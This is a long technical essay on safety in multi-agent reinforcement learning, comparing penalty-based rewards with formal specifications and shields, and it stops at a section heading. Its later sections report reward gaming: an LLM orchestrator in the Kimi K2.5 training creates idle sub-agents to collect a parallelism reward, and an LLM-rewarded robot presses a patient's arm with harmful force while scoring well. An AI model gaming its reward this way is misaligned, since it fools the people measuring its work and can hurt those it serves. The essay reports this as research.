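# Hand-designed rewards and formal synthesis for safe multi-agent reinforcement learning

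## Learning teams, rewards and safety requirements

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a form of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each guided by numerical rewards. An agent is any decision-maker that runs on software, such as a warehouse robot, a rescue drone or a car at a junction. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns numbers to events, rather than programming each move. A learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. Researchers have proposed MARL for traffic management, search and rescue, and the inspection of nuclear plants, where a mistake can wreck a machine or hurt someone.

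A common way to keep such a team safe is to penalise unsafe events with a negative reward whose size the designer chooses. Some researchers in formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, think this is not good enough. They would rather compute safe behaviour from a model of the environment and prove that it is safe. Judging that dispute requires knowing what a team of learners optimises and how a safety requirement is written so that a computer can check it.

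### The Markov game

The standard model of MARL is the Markov game. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a finite set of agents, a finite set of states S, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function P, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A state describes the whole situation, for instance the position of every robot. At each step every agent picks an action, and these actions together form the joint action. P gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and the joint action, which is what "Markov" means. Each agent then receives its own reward, which can depend on the other agents' actions.

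In their example, two robots, blue and orange, stand in a row of grid cells, and each can move left, move right or stay. A robot earns 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 and loses 1 for colliding with the other. With three actions each, the two robots have nine joint actions. Each added robot triples that number, so ten robots have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions at every step.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after twenty steps adds only about 1.2. In the corridor, γ is 1, so early and late rewards count equally. Each agent tries to learn a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policies. Agents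 that are pure teammates share one score. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) adds up the rewards of all agents and calls a joint policy team-optimal if no other joint policy has a higher expected total. Because this total is an average, it can be high even if a few runs end in a crash.

What one robot faces depends on what the other one does. From blue's side, the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s is

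Σ_b π_orange(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

where π_orange is orange's policy and the sum runs over orange's possible actions b. The transition function stays fixed throughout. But orange is learning too, so π_orange keeps changing, and the whole sum changes with it. Suppose orange spends early training mostly standing still. Blue learns that the cell beside orange is a fine place to be. Then orange discovers that moving left leads to 10 points, and what blue learned is out of date.

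Researchers call this non-stationarity. It slows learning, and as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues point out, it also means that the convergence proofs for single-agent learning do not carry over, because they assume a stationary environment. Outside some special settings, MARL has no general guarantee that learning converges. Riley's doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (2022), notes the same gap for agents that ignore each other while learning, but adds that such agents have still learned effective behaviour in practice.

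Safety depends on teammates in the same way. Adalat and colleagues give a two-agent case in which each agent chooses 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. Whether 1 is a safe choice therefore depends on what the other agent does. An agent that must be safe whatever its teammate does always has to choose 0, so if (1, 0) has the highest reward, the team never gets it. With a penalty, the agents have to learn to coordinate their choices while each is still adjusting to the other.

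Most current systems cope with this shifting by training centrally and executing separately. During training, the algorithm can use information from all agents, such as the full state and everyone's actions. Afterwards, each agent acts alone, using only what it can observe. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls this the most common arrangement, and the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls it the dominant one. It poses a safety problem because, by default, no central controller can stop a bad joint action once the team is at work.

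### Writing a requirement down

"The robots should not crash" is not yet something a computer can check. A specification is a safety requirement in the form of a formula that it can. The designer first fixes some labels that are true or false in each state, such as *collision* or *delivered*. A run of the system then becomes a sequence of labels, and a formula is either true or false of that sequence. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a widely used language for such formulas. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial, add four operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

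| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | φ holds at every step from now on | G ¬collision: the robots never collide |
| F φ | φ holds now or at some later step | F delivered: the parcel arrives sooner or later |
| X φ | φ holds at the next step | X ¬moving: the robot is still at the next step |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it | waiting U clear: the robot waits until the way is clear, and the way does become clear |

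G ¬collision, "always not collision", is the typical safety requirement for a team of robots.

A safety formula can be proved to hold and still allow a crash if it doesn't cover every way the robots can collide. In the corridor, the simplest specification forbids the two robots to be in the same cell. If blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4, and blue moves right while orange moves left, they swap places without ever sharing a cell, but real robots would collide. The formula that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use forbids a distance of zero between robots and also every joint action that would make two neighbouring robots collide, including this swap.

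Adalat and colleagues count a policy as satisfying a formula only if every run it could produce satisfies the formula. This is much stricter than requiring a low average number of collisions, because a policy fails even if its chance of producing a run with a collision is one in a billion.

Sometimes no policy can guarantee that a safety requirement is met, because motors fail and floors are wet. The requirement must then include a probability, and it is usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The formula P≤0.01 [F collision] means that the probability that a collision ever occurs is at most 0.01. In his thesis, Riley translates "the probability that more than 5 errors occur is less than 0.1" into P<0.1 [F errors > 5].

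Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, apply PCTL to two robots that patrol a simulated nuclear plant. The robots must visit each room three times without running out of battery or spending too long in one highly radioactive room. The formula P≥0.80 [F finished] requires them to finish the patrol with probability at least 0.8. The formulas for the battery (at least 0.35 must remain) and the risk of damage (at most 0.20) use another operator, R, which limits the expected total of a quantity.

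The expected totals that PCTL limits are the same kind of quantity as an expected return, so the formal specification and the reward function are more alike than the dispute makes them sound. PCTL adds separate limits. The designer sets one threshold for the battery and another for the damage, and success at the task cannot make up for exceeding either. A reward function would combine the same quantities into one sum. When the model is probabilistic, however, a limit on an expected total constrains only the average, so individual runs can still exceed it.

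The operators G and F also separate safety requirements from progress requirements, a distinction that is important later. A safety requirement, in the tutorial's phrase, means that "nothing bad ever happens". A progress requirement, which logicians call liveness, means that "something good eventually happens". Goodall and colleagues illustrate both with a small Pac-Man game and the formula G(¬ghost) ∧ F(food), under which Pac-Man must never touch the ghost and must eat the food at some point.

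When a run breaks a safety requirement, it does so at a definite step, and nothing that follows can repair the violation. The run up to and including that step is a *bad prefix*. If Pac-Man touches the ghost at step 12, then steps 1 to 12 are a bad prefix, however well the game goes afterwards. Because every violation has a bad prefix, a very simple monitor can check a safety requirement. The monitor for the ghost needs two states, "fine so far" and "violated", and it detects the violation as it happens. F(food), by contrast, has no bad prefixes, because even after a million steps without food, the logic still allows food at the next step. A monitor that only reads the labels can therefore never report that F(food) has failed.

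Safety requirements also have a weakness, because a team can meet them without doing anything useful. If both corridor robots choose "stay" for ever, they satisfy G ¬collision. A warehouse owner who has a proof of that formula still doesn't know whether parcels will move. Idleness is not always safe, since a robot that parks in the radioactive room soon breaks its exposure limit. But for collisions, which are the standard case, the designer has to ask for progress separately, with a formula like F finished or a reward for the task. Formal methods researchers know this. Adalat and colleagues keep the reward and aim for the highest team return among the policies that satisfy the safety formula.

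### Model checking, synthesis and shields

A computer can use a specification for model checking or synthesis. Model checking computes whether a model of a system satisfies the specification in every case the model allows. The user supplies the specification and a model that includes the team's behaviour, and the tool returns a verdict or a probability. Synthesis computes the behaviour itself. The user supplies the model and the specification, and the tool returns either a policy with a proof that it satisfies the specification or a report that it found no such policy.

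The same software can do both. Riley and colleagues describe their plant in the input language of PRISM, a tool for probabilistic models, with rooms as states and routes between rooms as actions. They then use PRISM to find a policy that stays within the limits and minimizes battery use and risk. PRISM returns the policy as a list of moves, each specifying a robot, its current room and its next room.

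A model checker for probabilistic systems works through the entire state space, so it accounts for rare chains of events that testing can miss. A tester runs the team many times and counts the crashes. If a team crashes in one episode out of 10,000, it will get through a test of 1,000 episodes without a crash about nine times out of ten.

The drawback is that the model can become very large. Even in a toy example that tracks only where two robots are among six rooms, and whether each room has had no visits, one, two or at least three, there are up to 36 × 4,096 = 147,456 combinations. Researchers call this growth the state-space explosion, and they usually handle it with an abstraction, a simplified model that keeps only what matters for the safety requirement. Riley and colleagues leave out how the robots move within a room and assume the worst-case battery use for each trip between rooms.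 They acknowledge that their guarantee applies to the model and may not hold where the model fails to capture the real problem.

A shield is a synthesised filter that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, while the agents learn and when they are in use. In the corridor, if orange tries to step left onto a blue robot that is staying put, the shield sends "stay" to the environment instead of "left". ElSayed-Aly and colleagues build the shield by solving a game between the team and its environment on an abstract model, so a shield also depends on a model being correct. The model can be coarse, because it only has to contain what affects collisions, and the agents can learn the rest.

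### The critique

Riley (2021) makes the point most bluntly in *Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Quantitative Verification*, a short paper about a doctoral project. He writes that putting the safety concerns into a reward function will not work because "it is not possible to capture such complex safety demands" in a simple numerical reward. In their patrol paper, Riley and colleagues similarly write that PCTL can define strict limits on safety, performance and reliability, while reward functions cannot. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues argue that "relying on reward functions only is not sufficient" to guarantee that learned policies are safe, for example that they avoid collisions. In June 2026, Adalat and colleagues wrote that the usual penalties are "insufficient to verify" a policy's safety after deployment.

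These statements are not equally well supported. Riley argues that safety often conflicts with the reward and so drops out of consideration. This is a reason to worry about badly chosen rewards, but it falls well short of showing that no reward could work. In his thesis a year later, he makes a milder claim, describing "difficulties" in finding objectives strict enough to prevent harm and loose enough to let the mission succeed. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues cite their own experiments. Adalat and colleagues make their remark in passing in an introduction, citing earlier work.

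None of them wants to abolish rewards. The shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues even penalises each agent whose action it corrects, so that the agent learns to avoid such actions. In 2021 they criticised the field for focusing mostly on optimising returns and neglecting guarantees. That criticism has some merit, but they also presented their own method as the first to give MARL safety guarantees in LTL. If that is right, designers before 2021 had few such methods available.

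More important, the critics are making different claims, and one can accept some of them and reject others.

A reward can express a safety requirement if there is a reward function whose best policies are all safe. Whether one exists is a question about the objective alone, which comes before any learning, and Riley's "not possible" claim depends on the answer. In the corridor example, a robot that crashes once on its way to cell 6 still comes out 9 points ahead, so crashing is the better policy if the robot would otherwise miss the goal. A penalty of 1,000 would make crashing the worse policy. Whether some penalty is always large enough is a mathematical question, and the answer may differ between "never collide" and "collide with probability at most 0.01".

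Even with a perfect reward, a team may not learn to satisfy the safety requirement. The agents have limited time to learn, and each must adapt to others that are also changing, so they may settle on something other than the best policy. The experiments of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues bear on this problem. It also matters *when* the team has to be safe. An agent has to explore, including by taking unsafe actions, to find out which actions are penalized. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore note that the negative reward in the corridor cannot completely prevent collisions during learning. These collisions are harmless in a simulator, but on a factory floor they are what the penalty was meant to prevent.

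A team trained with penalties may learn to be safe, but neither its return nor the size of the penalty can prove that it has. A high average return is compatible with a rare collision. A proof needs a model of the environment and the finished policies in a form that a model checker can analyze. The claim by Adalat and colleagues is hard to dispute here, but it is narrow because it concerns only what a penalty can establish about a policy. It does not rule out training a team with penalties and then using a model checker to verify the result.

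## Choosing a penalty for unsafe behaviour

Designers usually set a penalty by trial and error. They pick a value, train the team, and count the violations in the last few hundred episodes. They then raise the penalty if there are too many violations, or lower it if the robots have stopped doing their job, and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark for software that automates this work, describes the same loop of proposing, training, evaluating and revising for rewards in general.

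The search for a penalty tends to start from round numbers. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) had an agent cross a six-by-six grid while an adversary tried to run into it. The agent lost 1 for every step, gained 100 at the goal and lost 100 in a collision, which also ended the episode. A penalty of 100 can still make a risky route the better choice for the agent. Suppose it can keep clear of the adversary by taking a detour of ten extra steps, and that later rewards count in full. The detour lowers its return by 10, while a collision lowers it by about 200, because the agent loses 100 and also misses the 100 at the goal. The detour therefore raises the expected return only if it cuts the chance of a collision by more than about five percentage points, so an agent that maximises its expected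 return will accept a 4% risk of a collision to save ten steps.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose a shortcut brings a gain g and has a probability p of causing an unsafe event with penalty C. Taking it changes the expected return by g − pC, which is positive whenever p is below g/C. (If the unsafe event also cancels the gain, the threshold is g/(g + C), which is almost the same when C is much larger than g.) In the corridor, where g is 10 and C is 1, the threshold is above 1, so the shortcut increases the expected return even if a crash is certain. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the threshold to 1%, and lowering it to one in a million requires a penalty of ten million.

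Penalising each violation does not set a limit on violations. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and a robot meets a hundred shortcuts a day, each worth 10 and each with a 0.5% chance of a crash. The expected penalty for each shortcut is 5, which is less than the gain, so the robot takes them all. Its chance of at least one crash that day is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the specification was P≤0.01 [F collision], the team has failed it even though the robot's behaviour was optimal for the reward. A designer can calculate a penalty that meets the limit, but only by knowing how many shortcuts there will be and how much each is worth. Constrained learning algorithms start from the limit and adjust the penalty automatically.

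Published reward functions often penalise unsafe behaviour far too lightly. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that train cars by reinforcement learning and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to compare a trip that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total reward than staying parked.

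For the other two, Knox and colleagues computed the crash risk at which driving and staying parked are equally good, which is the threshold above in another form, and converted it to kilometres per collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, for example, a reward of 10 for arriving and a penalty of 1,000 for crashing break even at roughly one collision per 1,000 kilometres. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Such a low safety standard is excusable in only one of the nine, which came from a racing video game.

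These are arithmetic errors that the designers could have caught before training. They are not evidence that a penalty cannot express the requirement. The obvious remedy is a much larger C.

One objection to a heavy penalty, which Knox and colleagues discuss, is that a beginner crashes often, so it correctly learns not to drive and never gets the practice it needs to improve. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This is sensible for one car, but with several learners, a large penalty can stop the team from acting even after every agent has learned perfectly.

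### Two robots at a doorway

Suppose two robots, blue and orange, arrive at a doorway that is wide enough for one. Each must choose to go or to wait, without knowing what the other will choose. A robot that goes alone earns 10, a robot that waits earns 0, and if both go, each loses C. Blue's reward comes first in each pair:

| | Orange goes | Orange waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue goes** | −C, −C | 10, 0 |
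| **Blue waits** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy. Agents that each try to maximise their own return would naturally settle on one. This game has three Nash equilibria.

In the symmetric one, both robots go with the same probability q. If orange goes with probability q, then going earns blue 10(1 − q) − Cq on average, and waiting earns 0. Blue is willing to mix the two only if they are equally good, which happens when q = 10/(10 + C). The same holds for orange. Everything else follows from q:

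| Penalty C | Each robot goes | Both go and collide | Both wait | Exactly one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 6.25% | 56.25% | 37.5% |
| 990 | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 1.98% |

The higher penalty makes collisions 625 times rarer, but it also leaves the doorway almost unused. The robots gain nothing from the doorway at either penalty, since going is worth the same as waiting, and waiting is worth 0. Because q is above zero for every finite C, no finite penalty makes this equilibrium satisfy G ¬collision.

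In the other two equilibria, one robot always goes and the other always waits. They never crash, one gets through every time, and the pair earns 10. Neither robot would gain by changing its choice alone, because the one that waits would crash if it went, and the one that goes would lose its 10 if it waited. This holds whether C is 1 or 990.

I think this game explains much of the disagreement about rewards. The penalty expresses the safety requirement, since the two joint policies with the highest total reward are both perfectly safe. But they are mirror images, so no value of C favours one over the other. If blue learns the joint policy in which blue goes and orange learns the one in which orange goes, they crash.

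 A traffic rule such as "blue has priority" settles the matter at once, and no amount of penalty tuning is a substitute for it.

Agents that learn separately may break the tie by luck, but nothing guarantees that the equilibrium they settle on is the best one, as Devlin and Kudenko (2011) point out in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. Robots that run copies of a single policy and see the same thing are worse off, because they must go with the same probability and so can't reach either safe arrangement. The best such policy for the pair has each robot go with probability 5/(10 + C). At C = 30 that is 12.5%, so they still collide in one attempt out of 64.

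### When accidents are rare

A large penalty also makes learning harder for a statistical reason. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car learning to overtake. An episode has a return of −r if there is an accident, and otherwise a return between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre went. Accidents with probability p lower the expected return by pr. When pr is tiny, the learner may do better by driving recklessly and completing more manoeuvres. The designer therefore needs r to be much larger than 1/p to keep the accident probability down to p. This is the same g/C threshold as before, with a gain of about 1.

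The learner has to estimate its expected return from episodes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the variance of the return, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, is at least about pr². Suppose the accident probability p is one in a million and the penalty r is one million. Accidents then lower the expected return by 1. The variance is about 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² = one million, so the standard deviation is about 1,000. An average over n episodes has a standard error of about 1,000/√n, so it takes a million episodes to bring the error down to 1, which is still as large as the reduction the learner is trying to measure. A batch of a million episodes contains one accident on average, but more than a third of such batches contain none, and in those the learner sees no penalty for reckless behaviour.

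Their own target is stricter, an accident probability of one in a billion, and requires correspondingly more episodes. The standard method for reducing variance doesn't help much either. It subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, from each episode's return, but the rare accidents make that baseline just as hard to estimate.

This is a good argument against learning safety only from final outcomes when accidents occur at their natural rate. It is weaker when the designer has a simulator and can make crashes common by starting episodes a second before a likely one. It also matters little early in training, when an unskilled policy still causes many accidents. The penalty has less effect later, as the policy becomes nearly safe and accidents become too rare to provide much evidence.

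Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that hard safety constraints belong outside the learned policy. In their design, the policy picks a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each nearby car. A conventional planner then finds a path that fits these choices while following fixed rules to stay on the road and away from the predicted paths of other cars. The rules hold whatever the policy has learned, but they protect the passengers only if the predictions are right.

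### Shaping the reward

Another response to rare accidents is to penalise near misses, which are much more common. This is a form of reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate events so that the agent doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. Shaping speeds up learning, but it can also change which behaviour is best. If a robot earns 1 for each step towards its goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points forever by moving back and forth.

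Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher in more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the learner. With γ = 1, a robot that steps forward gains what it loses by stepping back, so shuttling earns nothing. Over a whole run, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel, and the return changes by exactly −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. No choice of actions affects that amount. (If the episode ends, the final state must have a fixed potential, usually zero, for the cancellation to work.) Ng, Harada and Russell used this form in 1999 to prove that shaping leaves the best policy of a single agent unchanged.

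Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, shaping changes an agent's return by the same constant whichever policy it follows, so its best response stays the same. Since this is true of every agent, the game keeps exactly the same Nash equilibria, no matter how many agents receive shaping.

What can change is which equilibrium they learn. Shaping alters what an agent tries first, and that alters what all the others experience. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one, where both agents must then pick the same action. A match pays 10 and a mismatch costs 10. They ran each version 100 times, for 100,000 episodes per run:

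| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best outcome, worth 10, about 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | The best outcome 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe branch, worth 9; the best outcome 0% of the time |
| Plain bonuses, with the largest for a mismatch | To mismatch |

The last two rows compare a badly chosen potential with a bonus outside the potential-based form. With the badly chosen potential, the agents lost a point, but they could not settle on a mismatch because mismatching is not an equilibrium. The bonus created a new equilibrium, which the agents reached.

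A collision penalty is not potential-based and shouldn't be, since its purpose is to change which policy is best. If the underlying reward makes crashing worthwhile, as in the corridor, the theorem implies that potential-based shaping will not fix this. In a repeated version of the doorway game, such shaping would preserve the symmetric equilibrium along with the safe ones. Potential-based shaping is still a good way to warn robots about near misses. A potential that drops as two robots approach each other penalises them for getting close and restores the lost reward when they separate. A fixed penalty for every step spent close together might instead teach them to avoid the doorway altogether.

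The 2011 proof also assumes that the potential stays fixed during learning, a restriction that Devlin and Kudenko (2012) address in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. One of the potentials that Nouwou Mindom and colleagues use violates this assumption because it depends on how often the agent has avoided a collision at each location so far, which changes during training.

Few designers seem to consider whether their shaping rewards are safe. Knox and colleagues found clear cases of shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, in 13 of the 19 driving publications they reviewed. They studied eight of those 13 closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe to add.

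In a team, the designer also has to decide who gets each extra reward. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trained two simulated cooks separated by a counter. One passes ingredients across and the other puts them in the pot. The pair learned to cooperate when they split the bonus for filling the pot, but not when all of it went to the cook who filled it, even though the team's total reward was the same in both cases. A designer who penalises only one robot for a collision, such as the one that moved last, is making the same kind of choice.

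### How people choose the numbers

Nearly all reward designers use trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards that way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

In one study, 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, designed a reward for a simple grid world. The agent has to stay fed for as much of a 200-step episode as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. They tried about four reward functions on average, and 53% submitted one whose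 best policy was wrong for at least some placements of the food and water.

The most common cause was a habit of ranking states. 83% of participants reasoned that the best state should get a 1, the worst a −1, and the rest something in between. But a learner adds up rewards over time, so a mildly good state that it can stay in may be worth more than a very good one that takes effort to reach. One participant gave a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink for ever. The corridor's penalty of 1 is the same kind of error, because it ranks states without accounting for how rewards add up.

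Booth and colleagues also found that people fit rewards to the algorithm they are using. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with another standard algorithm. In separate computational tests, one reward function kept the agent fed for about 232,000 steps over a whole training run with one algorithm and 107 with another. The gap was smaller but still large when they repeated the test with more runs.

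These results come from a single toy task with no safety requirement, so the percentages may not carry over to a warehouse, though the mechanism probably does. A penalty that reduced collisions to zero with one algorithm and learning rate may not do so with another, so a designer who changes either should count the violations again.

### Rewards written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models to automate the tuning loop. In Eureka, one of the best-known systems, the model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the best reward function, and gives the model training statistics so that it can write a better version. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents one run in which a robot arm had to press a button. Training on the best of the first eight rewards produced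 a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, while training on the worst produced one that never succeeded.

The same paper reports that model-written rewards "typically far surpass human-written ones", so anyone who tunes penalties by hand in late 2026 should probably consider letting a model do it. The model's reward is usually still a weighted sum, though, and the paper suggests that later rounds mostly adjust the weights, which is the same work people did by hand, done faster.

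Like the graduate student, the loop can correct only what its evaluation measures. In a task where a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itchy arm, a policy trained on a model-written reward scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the paper's authors rated videos of the learned behaviour, and their ratings of success correlated only weakly with benchmark scores on such tasks, partly because contact force is hard to see. On a set of humanoid robot tasks, nine of 67 learned policies earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The ratings come from only two people, but the simulated force on the arm does not depend on their judgement.

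For teams, Urgun and Gungor give the model measurements of which actions a draft reward favours and how it divides credit between agents. The resulting rewards led to higher task returns in two kitchen layouts and a foraging game than either hand-made rewards or rewards from the same model without the measurements. *GARDEN* (2026) has a model develop one reward program for a family of team scenarios, then reuses it unchanged in scenarios that were unavailable during its design. Both methods select rewards by task success, so a designer who cares about collisions would have to include them in the selection score.

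*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) goes further and argues that plain language can replace hand-made rewards. Its example is "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions", which it calls "more expressive than any scalar function". The sentence may be more expressive, but a language model then translates it into reward code, and the robots are trained only on the numbers that code produces. The code contains a weight for collisions and a weight for efficiency, and their ratio determines how much collision risk the robots will take. The designer no longer chooses that ratio and may not know what it is.

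### Steering a team of language models

Designers also add reward terms when the agents are themselves language models. The clearest public example, according to Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. One model, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts and hands them to sub-agents that work in parallel. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the orchestrator's reward as

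r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the finished job. On its own, it did not prevent what Kimi Team call "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything with a single agent. r_parallel therefore rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. But this encourages it to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, which the report calls "spurious parallelism", so r_finish rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. Kimi Team also limit the length of an episode, counting only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group, so extra sub-agents bring little benefit unless they shorten the work.

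None of these terms is a safety penalty, but they accumulated the way safety penalties often do. A term fixes a problem, agents exploit the term, and the designers add another to stop the exploit. Kimi Team also avoided the hardest part of multi-agent learning by training only the orchestrator and keeping the sub-agents frozen. They did this because a good final answer doesn't show that every sub-agent did well, and because training all the agents together is unstable. The orchestrator's teammates therefore don't change as it learns.

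During training, λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero, so by the end the orchestrator is optimising only for the finished job. That works for a reward that only hints at how to get started. A collision penalty, however, can start small while the agents are unskilled, as in the schedule that Knox and colleagues propose, but must be at full strength when training ends.

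## What tuned penalties achieved in experiments

In published experiments, the safety of teams trained with penalties depended at least as much on the learning algorithm and the amount of training as on the penalty. Some of the worst results come from two robots that trained for 1,000 episodes on small grids. The best come from simulated city traffic, where the agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training and then averaged about 3 million kilometres between incidents.

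### Two robots on four small maps

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested penalties on four grid maps called ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY. On each map, two robots must reach their own targets without colliding. A robot earns 100 for arriving and loses 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other robot. Each pair trained for 1,000 episodes and then ran ten evaluation episodes. The researchers repeated this procedure ten times.

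The experiments compared two learning algorithms. In independent Q-learning, each robot estimates the value of its own actions and ignores that the other robot is learning too. In CQ-learning, the robots also act independently most of the time, but each takes the other into account where it has detected a conflict.

The researchers first tested whether a larger collision penalty would stop collisions. For the independent learners, it did not reliably stop them, and it made the robots take longer to reach their targets. On the MIT and SUNY maps, some of these pairs stopped heading for their targets altogether. With CQ-learning, collisions fell quickly at a fairly low penalty, but not to zero.

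They then added shields to CQ-learning. One version uses a single shield for the whole map, and the other uses several shields that each watch a small block of cells. Each entry below gives collisions, steps and reward, in that order, with the smallest possible number of steps after the name of the map:

| Map | Independent learners | CQ-learning | CQ-learning, one shield | CQ-learning, several shields |
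|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR (5) | 20.3 / 30.4 / −10.2 | 0.4 / 8.7 / 89.5 | 0 / 7.0 / 93.9 | 0 / 7.3 / 93.7 |
| Pentagon (10) | 11.6 / 46.6 / −19.2 | 0.2 / 11.0 / 89.0 | 0 / 12.1 / 88.4 | 0 / 13.2 / 84.9 |
| MIT (18) | 0 / 20.8 / 77.3 | 0.9 / 42.9 / 30.4 | 0 / 28.4 / 73.9 | 0 / 30.0 / 38.0 |
| SUNY (10) | 72.6 / 34.8 / −160.2 | 0.3 / 14.0 / 84.8 | 0 / 12.0 / 88.4 | 0 / 14.0 / 83.8 |

The collision counts are probably totals over the ten evaluation episodes, since 72.6 collisions would hardly fit into one episode of 35 steps.

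The shielded robots never collided, and with a single shield they also earned more reward than unshielded CQ-learners on three of the four maps. But on the MIT map, the independent learners, which had no shield, earned the highest reward of the four methods, with no collisions and only about three steps more than necessary. On the SUNY map, robots trained with the same algorithm and the same penalty of 30 collided about seven times per episode, so a designer who tuned the penalty on the MIT map would not have seen the problem there.

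Changing the algorithm helped far more than changing the penalty. On the SUNY map, CQ-learning cut collisions from 72.6 to 0.3 without changing the reward. This result is consistent with the doorway game, where the robots' problem was coordination.

The experiment has two weaknesses that make penalties look worse than they are. First, the independent learners took 47 steps on the Pentagon map, where 10 would do, so after 1,000 episodes they had barely learned the task, let alone how to do it safely. Second, the robots still chose a random action 5% of the time during evaluation. Two robots make 20 choices in a ten-step episode, so on average one is random, and a random step beside another robot can cause a crash even if the learned policy is perfect. A shield blocks such a step, whereas a penalty only lowers the reward afterwards. The CQ-learners' two to nine collisions per hundred episodes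 may come partly from this randomness, and a fairer test of the penalty would have turned off random actions during evaluation.

### Four agents learning to navigate

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also ran two navigation tests with four agents using MADDPG, a deep-learning algorithm in which each agent learns to predict the others. They counted collisions over 20,000 training episodes. Agents without shields collided about 207 times in the "cross" test and about 14,419 times in the "antipodal" test, while agents with shields never collided in either.

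These collisions happened during learning, so they don't show how safe the finished policies were. They also provide little evidence about *tuned* penalties, because the penalty for a collision was only 1 and the researchers report no attempt to find a better value for these tests.

In the antipodal test, the unshielded team collided in roughly seven out of ten episodes, assuming at most one collision per episode, and earned more reward than the shielded team even after collision penalties. The shield enforced collision avoidance, which the reward function gave almost no weight.

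### Ten cars in a row

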